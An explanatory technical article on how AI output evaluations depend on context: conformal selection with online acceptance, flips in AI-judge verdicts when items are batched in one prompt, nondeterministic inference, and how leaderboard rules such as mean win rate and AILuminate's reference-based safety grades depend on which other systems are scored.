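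Suppose five outputs have e-values of 20, 12, 10, 2 and 0.5. The estimated share of bad outputs among those accepted is 25% for accepting one, 21% for two, 17% for three, 63% for four and 100% for five. An operator who needs at least two outputs can choose to accept three after seeing these estimates. The guarantee is that the true bad share divided by the estimate is at most 1 on average, so the average estimate is only approximately an upper limit on the false discovery rate. The estimates still depend on the rest of the batch. The main experiments used job-placement records, molecules and sensor readings, not AI outputs.

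### When later outputs undo an acceptance

Outputs often arrive one at a time, and rerunning the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can reverse an earlier acceptance. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 10% limit. An output with p = 0.1 arrives first and passes, because the cut for a batch of one is 0.10. Then an output with p = 0.2 arrives. The cuts are now 0.05 and 0.10, and both p-values exceed them. The procedure therefore withdraws its acceptance of the first output, which is no use if a user has already read it.

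Liu and colleagues' method never withdraws an acceptance, though it may later accept an output it had held back. Its name suggests the opposite because "rejecting" the statistical hypothesis that an output is bad means accepting the output. Each output gets a fixed weight γ on arrival, and all the weights sum to at most 1. The method accepts an output if p ≤ kαγ, where k is the largest number such that at least k outputs meet this condition. New arrivals can't lower k because the existing weights don't change, so an accepted output stays accepted. The ordinary procedure instead gives every output in a batch of m a weight of 1/m, which shrinks as the batch grows.

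The drawback is that an output's place in the queue affects its verdict. In the main experiments, the weights started at 0.01 and fell by 1% with each arrival. For the same k, the 200th output needed a p-value about seven times lower than the first did.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a stream of 200 TriviaQA questions with LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The average share of wrong answers among those accepted was below the limit at all four points they checked. In a test on job applications with a 20% limit, the method's power after 200 applicants was about 0.8, compared with about 0.1 for a rule that used the same weights but ignored the other applicants' p-values. This result supports letting the other applicants affect each verdict, although the simpler rule is designed to meet a stricter standard, limiting the chance of accepting even one unqualified applicant.

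The guarantee assumes that the stream doesn't change over time, and the method gets no feedback on whether its acceptances were right. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) addresses the lack of feedback by adding to the calibration set as true outcomes become known, which can also help the evaluator adapt to new kinds of output. An output's p-value then depends on when the output arrives, even before the procedure compares it with any others.

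## Do outputs judged in one prompt change one another's verdicts?

Under conformal selection, the other outputs in a batch can change an output's verdict but not its raw score. When an AI judge scores several outputs in one prompt, the others can change an output's raw score too, even if the operator asks for absolute verdicts and never normalises the scores.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. Suppose a prompt contains 25 items, x₀ to x₂₄, and the judge writes the verdicts y₀ to y₂₄ in order. The probability of its verdict on item t is then

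p(yₜ | x₀, …, x₂₄, y₀, …, yₜ₋₁).

A separable judge's verdict would depend only on xₜ and the shared instructions, but nothing in a standard language model enforces this. Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other items' texts the *text channel* and the influence of earlier verdicts the *verdict channel*. The first item's verdict has no earlier verdicts to influence it, but the other 24 texts still come before it and can influence it.

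Telling the judge to treat the items separately doesn't make its verdicts independent. Two of the study's three prompts included such an instruction (in one, "Each answer is graded on its own"), and decisions still changed with the batch.

### How many decisions change?

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, the judge rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as harmful if it reached the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, the judge compared students' short science answers with a reference answer, and only fully correct answers passed. In the third task, the judge predicted a review's star rating from its text, with four stars as the pass mark. People wrote all of these texts, so the study is not direct evidence about AI outputs.

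Each model judged every item alone and in three random divisions of the 2,000 items into batches of 25. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. As baselines, Xie and Alanwar kept each batch the same and made changes that shouldn't matter: renaming the item labels (m0 instead of c0), rewording the instruction, or running the same prompts one at a time. The table gives the flip rate between two random divisions, with the largest baseline rate in brackets.

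| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |

On harm and grading, the flip rates are 6.5 to 13.3 points above the largest baseline. Across six batches, between a quarter and a half of the items did not get the same decision every time.

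These five models have 4 to 9 billion parameters. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did better on the same two tasks, with flip rates of 6 to 15%, or 4.2 to 9.1 points above the largest baseline. But larger models didn't always do better. On the comments, Qwen3-32B's batched decisions differed from its single-item decisions 17.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% for Qwen3-8B.

Star ratings were more stable because the task is easier. The written rating still changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, but usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the pass mark.

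Batching only the items that the judge is confident about doesn't prevent verdicts from changing. On harm and grading, verdicts on items that a model was confident about when it judged them alone changed 6 to 21% of the time, compared with 14 to 38% for the others. Smaller batches don't help much either. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item decisions, compared with 12 to 23% with 50.

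Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a moderation system for Chinese video comments, which sent 16 comments per request to a closed model. On two public test sets, batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of the model's decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. The model answered for each comment separately, with the others as shared context, so the effect doesn't require the verdict channel.

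### Order, slot and membership

An item's context has three parts: the order of its neighbours, its own place in the prompt (its *slot*) and which items are its neighbours (its *membership*). Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing some parts of the context while keeping the others fixed. The results for Qwen3-8B on the harm task were:

| What changes | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order | 9.3% |
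| Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Order and membership | 13.0% |
| Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Half of each flip rate equals the variance that the changed parts add to the decision, so subtraction gives each part's contribution. Membership adds 2.1 points (14.9 − 12.8), the slot adds 1.9 (14.9 − 13.0), and order alone adds 9.3. The remaining 1.6 points come from the interaction between slot and membership. The split between order and the interaction is approximate because the order test covered only five of the 25 slots and left four of each item's 24 neighbours in place.

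Across the five smaller models on harm and grading, order accounted for 62 to 80% of the flips and membership for at most 14%. So most flips would happen even if the same 25 items always shared a prompt, as long as their order changed. Reordering the neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and about 10 to 12% in the other tested slots, which makes sense because the first verdict has no earlier ones to follow.

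### Why small shifts in scores flip many decisions

Suppose moving an item to a new batch typically shifts its score by 0.02. The decision can flip only if the score is within about 0.02 of the threshold. If the typical shift doubles, about twice as many items are close enough to flip. The number of flips therefore grows roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the shifts, which is the square root of their variance.

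Xie and Alanwar make this exact with a model in which an item's scores in two contexts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of the variance that comes from the context is then D = 1 − ρ. With the threshold at the median score, the flip rate is

arccos(ρ)/π, which is close to √(2D)/π when D is small.

If the context contributes 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, compared with 14.4% if it contributes 10%, so a share ten times as large produces only about three times as many flips. By this model's estimate, the context contributed 6 to 24% of the variance on harm and grading, and less than 1% on star ratings.

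AUROC, which measures only how well a judge ranks harmful items above harmless ones, is much less sensitive to context. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless items follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation, their centres are 1.2 standard deviations apart, and a tenth of each curve's variance comes from the context. The AUROC is 0.802, and removing the context's influence would raise it only to 0.814. Yet with a threshold halfway between the centres, about 12% of decisions change from one context to another.

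In the experiments, batching changed AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 for the five smaller models. For Gemma-4 on the harm task, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, but the share of comments the model flagged fell from 49% to 31%. An operator who checked only AUROC might approve the batched judge without noticing this drop.

Accuracy can also hide flips. When a decision has only two possible values, a flip means that the judge was right in one condition and wrong in the other. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in the two conditions and e₁₂ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both, the flip rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂. Suppose a judge gets 500 of 2,000 items wrong in each of two batch arrangements, so its accuracy is 75% both times. If it gets the same 500 items wrong, no decisions flip, but if the two sets of errors don't overlap, half of the decisions flip.

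Flips can also affect some groups more than others. In an earlier run with a different sample of comments, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments that targeted a race when it judged them one at a time and 35% in batches. GLM-4 flagged more of the same comments in batches than one at a time.

### Does voting help?

If most of the instability comes from order, judging each batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict for each item should reduce it. A 2024 method called BatchPrompt does this. Xie and Alanwar tested it by randomly dividing the items into batches twice and judging every batch in nine orders. Majority votes over three orders reduced the number of verdicts that differed between the two divisions to 71 to 76% of the number from a single run. Votes over five orders reduced it to 60 to 69%, and votes over nine, which require nine runs per batch instead of one, reduced it to 52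 to 60%.

Voting works poorly for two reasons. First, reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so the effect of membership remains. According to the fitted model, 4.5 to 8.9% of items would still flip however many orders the operator used. Second, a majority vote ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Even with no membership effect, nine votes would leave 42 to 45% of the flips, whereas averaging the nine scores would leave 34 to 37%.

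Taking a majority vote over different batches also averages out the effect of which items are judged together. Yet the majority verdict over 15 random batches still differed from the single-item verdict for 12.6% of items on average, compared with 16.0% for one batch. Adjusting the threshold so that batched judging passed or flagged as many items as single-item judging lowered the 12.6% only to 10.4%. Batching therefore shifts the verdicts on particular items systematically, as well as making them noisier.

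Where the single-item verdict disagreed with the 15-batch majority, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the single-item verdict isn't always better. The case for judging items alone is that an item's verdict then doesn't depend on somebody else's comment or answer.

### Editing the judge's answer

Xie and Alanwar tested how the batch affects a verdict by changing either the other items' texts or the judge's earlier verdicts. For each task, they placed each of 200 target items thirteenth, and separately last, in a batch of 25. They stopped the judge just before it wrote the target's score, made the edit, and read off the probability of each possible score. Without any edit, this procedure reproduced the original verdict for 97.8 to 99.5% of placements on the harm and grading tasks. The table shows how often each edit changed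 the target's decision on those tasks.

| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Verdicts from another batch, original texts | 7–23% |
| Texts from another batch, original verdicts | 9–26% |
| Texts and verdicts from another batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced with the same items' single-item verdicts | 2–12% |

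Changing only the texts or only the verdicts had about as much effect as changing both, so their effects overlap rather than add up. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level usually had a larger effect than shuffling them, so their content matters too. Part of the effect of changing only one may come from the mismatch, because a judge would not normally see one batch's texts followed by another batch's verdicts. Replacing both avoids this mismatch and still changed up to 22% of decisions.

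### The case for judging outputs together

Other researchers put items in one prompt so that the judge can compare them. In *BatchEval*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that a judge with only a written criterion may give a 2 to both of two texts that people would rate 1.8 and 2.2, but can give them different scores if it sees them together. They had GPT-4 score texts in batches of ten, redrew the batches after each round, and averaged each text's scores over five rounds. On four tasks, including dialogue and story writing, the averages correlated 10.5% more strongly with human ratings than scores from the best earlier methods did, at 64% of the cost.

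The gain depended on which texts shared a prompt. On one dialogue benchmark, the average correlation was 0.752 when each batch mixed good and bad texts, 0.731 with random batches and 0.671 when a batch contained texts of similar quality. The better of two earlier methods that scored texts one at a time reached 0.682 without worked examples and 0.700 with them. Yuan and colleagues also found that the scores in a batch tended to be too high or too low as a group, relative to the same texts' averages over all rounds, and that this bias was smallest in the mixed batches.

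*BatchEval* makes use of this instability by averaging a text's scores from different batches. For any set of scores for one text, the squared error of their average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the scores. Suppose people rate a text 3, and the judge gives it 2 in one batch and 4 in another. Each score is off by 1, but the average is exactly right. If the operator runs only one batch and the pass mark is 3.5, however, whether the text passes depends on which batch it was in.

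More recent work also supports joint scoring. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without human labels to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The training signal came from a language model that scored several solutions together. The trained model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging each solution alone, although some of this gain may come from the training. The trained model scores each solution separately, so its verdicts don't depend on a batch.

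Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could be misleadingly high whenever all the solutions had the same proposed label, such as "error in step three", regardless of where the errors really were. The earlier labels acted as examples for the later ones, much as in the verdict channel, and the method needed a correction for this.

Batching can also lower accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check AI responses to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. Putting all the criteria in one call, rather than one call each, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and agreement between repeated calls also fell in seven of eight. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria early or in the middle of the list. The study batched criteria for a single response, not multiple responses,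 so it shows only that verdicts in a shared prompt can interfere with one another. It also measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not human labels.

Batching can therefore improve average accuracy while making single verdicts less stable. Suppose it corrects 120 wrong decisions out of 1,000 but makes 80 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but 200 decisions have changed, and a different batch may change different ones. Similarly, on the harm task in Xie and Alanwar's study, batching raised the larger models' AUROC by 0.011 to 0.057, but 8.4 to 14.6% of their decisions changed from one random division into batches to another. When these models judged comments alone, they gave many of them the same level. Batching broke some of those ties, which is the advantage that Yuan and colleagues claim for comparison.

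Whether batching is acceptable therefore depends on how the operator uses the scores. A researcher estimating the average quality of 10,000 responses may benefit from it. Pipal and colleagues (2026), cited by Xie and Alanwar, found that in social-science annotation, batches of 25 to 100 items reduced accuracy by less than two points for most current models and cut token costs by more than 80%. But for a company that blocks individual responses, a change in 15% of decisions matters even if accuracy stays the same.

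### When the server groups the requests

Judging one item per prompt doesn't make scores perfectly reproducible. Servers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic for each one. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

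Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The programs that carry out the model's calculations, called kernels, may split up a sum differently depending on how many requests the server handles at once, which can change the result. If exactly the same requests arrive together again, the results are the same, but a user doesn't control how busy the server is. The model never receives the text of the other requests as input, whereas an AI judge scoring several outputs in one prompt receives all of them.

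The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions with standard kernels but identical completions with the modified ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of such differences, and describes similar kernels built into the serving software SGLang.

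These numerical effects are usually small. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to assess whether sets of passages contained enough evidence to answer a question, with one set per prompt. Adding new records to the job changed how the software grouped the old ones. For one judge, 82.7% of the old scores stayed exactly the same. In comparisons between complete passage sets and broken ones, the result changed in 17 of 2,214 pairs (0.77%), and the two scores in each of those pairs were less than 0.001 apart. However, one record's score moved by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues could not explain this change and did not attribute it to rounding.

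Xie and Alanwar measured numerical noise from rounding by running the same 25-item prompts one at a time instead of in groups. This changed 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on harm and grading, so the noise can account for only a small part of the 11 to 22% that changed with a new batch.

### One item per prompt

Operators batch items mainly to avoid paying for the same instructions with every item. Many services can now store the processed instructions and reuse them for later requests at a fraction of the normal price. The table compares input costs per item, in full-price tokens, for shared instructions of S = 2,000 tokens, items of L = 100 tokens, batches of k = 25 items and a stored-token price of c = 0.1 times the normal price. It leaves out the cost of the judge's answers and of storing the instructions the first time.

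| Method | Cost per item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 2,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached instructions | cS + L | 300 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 180 |
| Batch, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 108 |

Caching removes most of the extra cost of judging items alone. Judging alone with a cache is cheaper than batching without one when c is below 1/k, which here means batches of fewer than ten. The relative difference also shrinks as items get longer. If each output has 1,000 tokens instead of 100, judging it alone with a cache costs 1,200, compared with 1,080 in an uncached batch and 1,008 in a cached one.

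The cache works only if all the shared text, including the question to the judge, comes before the item. The commercial services that Xie and Alanwar checked also require a minimum of 512 to 4,096 shared tokens, depending on the model. An operator who runs the model on its own hardware can reuse instructions of any length with almost no extra computation. The operator can also put several items in one prompt and block the model's access to the others while it judges each one. This makes the verdicts separable only if an item's label and position in the prompt don't affect its verdict either.

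Ordinary batching may do little harm if the instructions are short and the items are easy to judge, as with star ratings. An operator can check this without labels by having the evaluator judge a sample of items alone and in two random sets of batches, then counting how many verdicts change.

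## Does a system's rank or grade depend on which other systems are scored?

Leaderboards apply relative scoring to whole AI systems instead of single outputs. A leaderboard runs each system on many tasks, usually sets of questions, and combines the results into one ranking. The tasks are often scored on different scales, so an average of the raw scores may mean little. Many leaderboards therefore compare the systems on each task and average the results.

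A common rule is *mean win rate*. A system's win rate on a task is the share of the other systems that it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average over all tasks. Without ties, the win rate on a task equals the percentile (r − 1)/(n − 1) used earlier for outputs, where n is now the number of systems on the leaderboard.

### How weak systems can change the leader

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three tasks. System A scores 10 on all of them, while system B scores 12, 12 and 8. The table shows how their mean win rates change when weaker systems that score 9 on every task join the leaderboard.

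| System | Scores | A and B only | One weaker system added | Two weaker systems added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| B | 12, 12, 8 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

B ranks above A at first. Adding one system ties them, and adding a second puts A ahead, even though A's and B's scores stay the same and both added systems do worse than A on every task.

The order of A and B depends on their total wins over all tasks, because every system faces the same number of opponents. If we ignore ties, a newcomer changes the difference between their totals only on tasks where it scores between them. On each of those tasks, it adds one win to the total of whichever scored higher and none to the other's. In the example, 9 lies between 8 and 10 on the third task but not between 10 and 12 on the first two, so each newcomer gives A one more win than it gives B.

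Perlitz and colleagues consider B clearly better, but there is a case for A. If nobody knows whether two points on the third task are worth as much as two points on the first, the number of systems scoring between A and B on a task is some evidence of how large the gap is. Two systems score between them on the third task and none on the other two. This evidence, however, depends on which other systems were scored.

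HELM, a Stanford benchmark of language models, ranked systems by mean win rate over 16 groups of tasks. Perlitz and colleagues found that its top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, changed places depending on whether the leaderboard included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. They expect such swaps to be common because companies usually release a model in several sizes, and the largest tends to beat the smaller ones on every task, while another company's model beats them on only some.

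A developer could exploit this by submitting many copies of its own model, each slightly worse on every task. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this deliberately, but they argue that a system should rise on a benchmark only if its results improve.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Mean win rate lacks a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A rule has this property if the overall order of two systems depends only on how each task orders those two. The "irrelevant alternatives" are all the other systems.

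The term comes from the theory of voting. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can have four reasonable properties at once. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to leaderboards by treating each task as a voter and each system as a candidate. With at least three systems and several tasks, no rule that uses only the tasks' rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

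- Every possible combination of task rankings produces a complete overall ranking without contradictions.
- If every task ranks one system above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task decides the order of every pair by itself.
- The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Mean win rate meets the first three conditions and fails the fourth. Another rule, *pairwise majority*, puts one system above another if it wins on more tasks. This satisfies independence, since no other system enters the comparison, but it can fail the first condition. An example from Zhang and Hardt with nine tasks shows both problems:

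| Number of tasks | Order of X, Y and Z, best first | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Under mean win rate, X and Y are tied at ten wins each before W is added. Adding W puts Y ahead, with 19 wins to X's 16 (the paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16), even though the order of X, Y and Z within each task hasn't changed. Under pairwise majority, adding W can't change how the other three compare with each other, but they have no consistent order even without W, because X beats Y on six of the nine tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five.

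The theorem doesn't cover rules that use raw scores. If a leaderboard averages raw scores, adding a system doesn't change the other systems' averages, so it can't change their order relative to each other. But the tasks' scales have to be comparable. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average, and that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than equally impressive progress on hard ones.

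The theorem proves only that any given rule will fail on some combination of task rankings. A real leaderboard may never contain such a combination, so we also can't use the theorem to predict how often a ranking will go wrong.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how unstable existing leaderboards are. They expected instability to grow with *diversity*, the extent to which the tasks rank the systems differently. For n tasks and m systems, they add up each system's ranks over all tasks. If Σ is the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average, diversity is

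W = 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m)).

If all the tasks agree, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are close together and W is near 1.

Under mean win rate, adding new systems can reverse the order of two existing ones only if tasks disagree about which of the two is better. If every task puts A above B, any newcomer that lands between them adds to A's lead, so no set of newcomers can put B ahead.

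Zhang and Hardt measured instability on eleven leaderboards that use mean win rate. They ranked the top fifth of the systems on their own, then searched for the subset of the remaining systems whose addition would change this ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, the additions could move at least one top system by at least half of the available places. On one leaderboard for image generators, the additions could reverse 40% of the pairs. That leaderboard had 26 systems, so its top fifth contained only about five, and half of the available places was two.

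Zhang and Hardt found a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and instability when they measured instability by the share of reversed pairs, and 0.50 when they measured it by the largest change in rank. These are moderate correlations from a small number of leaderboards, several of which share systems. Zhang and Hardt also had to estimate missing scores, which may have distorted the diversity figures. They searched for the worst case, so adding a typical system would change the rankings less, but they may have missed worse combinations.

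The paper reports a stronger correlation, 0.96 for reversed pairs, from a different test on seven benchmarks that average raw scores. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which keeps the systems in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the worst choice of random answers reversed 54% of the pairs. On SuperGLUE, with a diversity of 0.13, it reversed 12%. These results show the effect of changing the tasks' weights when tasks disagree, rather than the effect of changing which other systems are scored, which doesn't alter a system's place when raw scores are averaged.

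### When majority votes produce a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ask what happens without that requirement. They treat metrics, rather than tasks, as the voters. For example, accuracy, response time and answer length may each rank the systems differently on the same set of questions.

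They first demonstrate the problem on a high-school history test. They ranked 15 models by their average rank on the three metrics, which gives the same order as mean win rate. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, below GPT-3.5, partly because Llama-2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude-3-Opus. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

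Pairwise majority prevents such reversals but can produce cycles. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

*Beyond Arrow* gives three conditions, each of which is enough to rule out cycles:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** It is possible to line up the systems so that each metric has one favourite and ranks systems lower the further they are from it on either side. The number of metrics must be odd.
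- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more systems splits into two groups such that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. The number of metrics must again be odd.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems.

The reasoning behind the first condition is easiest to see for the winner. If we order the metrics by where their top-ranked systems stand in the line, the middle metric's top system beats every other system. When another system stands to its right, the middle metric and all the metrics whose top systems are further left rank the middle metric's top system higher, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for a system to its left.

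On questions about human ageing, for example, a later version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time, and an earlier version of GPT-4 on length. These rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle, and it beat each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues tested the conditions on MMLU with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations, at least one condition held on all 57 subjects. The choice of metrics made a large difference. The table shows how often each property held on a single subject with three metrics.

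| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first row isn't very informative, because its accuracy metrics are four versions of the same test that differ in how strictly an answer must match. The last row is closer to the tradeoff a buyer makes between accuracy and speed, and about a fifth of its cases had no consistent order. Most of the model sets also had only three to five models, and the conditions held less often in larger sets. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, one of the conditions held on only 4 of 80 datasets. Even so, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking on 40 of the 80, and on another 21, one model beat all the others.

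Under pairwise majority, a leaderboard still depends partly on which systems are entered. A new system can't reverse the order of two existing ones, but it can create a cycle with them, and then no ranking agrees with all the majority results. The theorems also cover only the ranking on each dataset. They don't guarantee independence when Gordienko and colleagues combine the datasets by choosing the most representative of the separate rankings. The researchers recommend testing for the conditions and, if there is no consistent ranking or outright winner, publishing a shortlist of systems that each beat everything outside it.

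### Which rule is hardest to rig?

Mean win rate's resistance to cheating partly offsets its dependence on other entrants. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, consider a developer who cheats by training a model on the benchmark's own questions. They assume that this gives the model a perfect score on every task it trains on and changes nothing else. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of tasks it would have to train on to reach first place. The table gives the median as a share of all tasks.

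| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

An average score is easier to rig than an average percentile. Suppose the leader scores 70% on each of 57 tasks, and a cheating model scores 60% but can get a perfect score on any task by training on it. The model trails by 570 points in total and gains 40 from each perfect score, so training on 15 tasks is enough to overtake the leader. Now suppose the leaderboard has thousands of systems and uses percentiles, and those same scores put the leader at the 95th percentile on each task and the cheating model at the 50th. The model trails by 2,565 percentile points in total and gains only 50 from each perfect score, so it has to train on about 52 tasks.

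The median describes a typical model, but cheating is most worrying when the model is already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would put 0.98% of the models in first place under the average, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The uncertainty ranges for the last two overlap, so mean win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise majority for these models.

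Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact solutions for both leaderboards.

The study doesn't test whether a developer can rig a leaderboard by adding systems. Under mean win rate, a developer might not need to cheat on any questions if it can enter enough weaker versions of its own model. Under an average or pairwise majority, added systems can't reverse the order of two existing ones. A leaderboard's operator therefore has to decide whether cheating on questions or adding systems is more likely. Limiting the number of entries per developer would make mean win rate safer. HELM used average scores for a leaderboard it launched in 2025, partly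 because mean win rate depends on the other entrants.

Another remedy is to compare every system with a fixed panel of reference systems. New entrants then can't change anyone's win rate, but the ranking can depend on which systems are in the panel. Against a panel of one system that scores 9, 9 and 9, system A from the first example wins on all three tasks and B wins on two. If the panel system instead scores 11, 11 and 7, B wins on all three and A wins on only one.

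### Safety grades set by a reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares systems with a reference. It tests each chatbot with prompts designed to draw out dangerous or otherwise unacceptable responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of AI evaluators then decides which responses violate a written standard. Most of the grades depend on other systems, although the verdict on each response doesn't.

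Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out the rules for version 1.0. A system's score S is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard. Dividing S by the reference's score gives a ratio, which determines every grade except the highest:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
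| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

The reference comes from "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their two scores. At least two accessible systems therefore always earn a grade of Good or better.

The next table shows a hypothetical system whose violation rate stays at 6% while better accessible systems appear. All the figures are invented, on the assumption that MLCommons recalculates the reference each time.

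| Violation rates of accessible systems | Reference | Ratio for the 6% system | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9%, 5% | 5% | 1.2 | Good |
| 1.9%, 3%, 5% | 3% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 1.5%, 1.9%, 3%, 5% | 1.9% | 3.2 | Poor |

The system gives the same number of unacceptable responses in the last row as in the first. A buyer who requires a grade of Good would accept the system when it is graded against the first reference but reject it against the other two.

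Unlike with mean win rate, a new reference can't reverse the order of two systems' ratios, because it divides both scores by the same number. It does change the range of violation rates that each grade covers. Good covers rates between 2.5% and 7.5% with a 5% reference, but between 0.95% and 2.85% with a 1.9% reference. Large or closed systems can't be part of the reference, so they don't affect other systems' grades, however safe they are.

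One accessible system can still make a large difference. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an MLCommons results page for version 1.0, lists the accessible model Gemma 2 9b as Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference's. Under the published rules, the reference must then have come from another accessible system that gave at least twice as many unacceptable responses as Gemma. If one more accessible system had matched Gemma's rate, the reference would have fallen by at least half, and the system that had set it would have dropped from Good to Fair or worse.

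### Why MLCommons grades relatively

MLCommons wanted one grade that a non-specialist could use to decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. A violation rate of 2% means little to someone who doesn't know what is achievable, and the reference shows what small, widely available systems have already achieved. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard without anyone having to decide when to tighten it, as they would with a fixed threshold.

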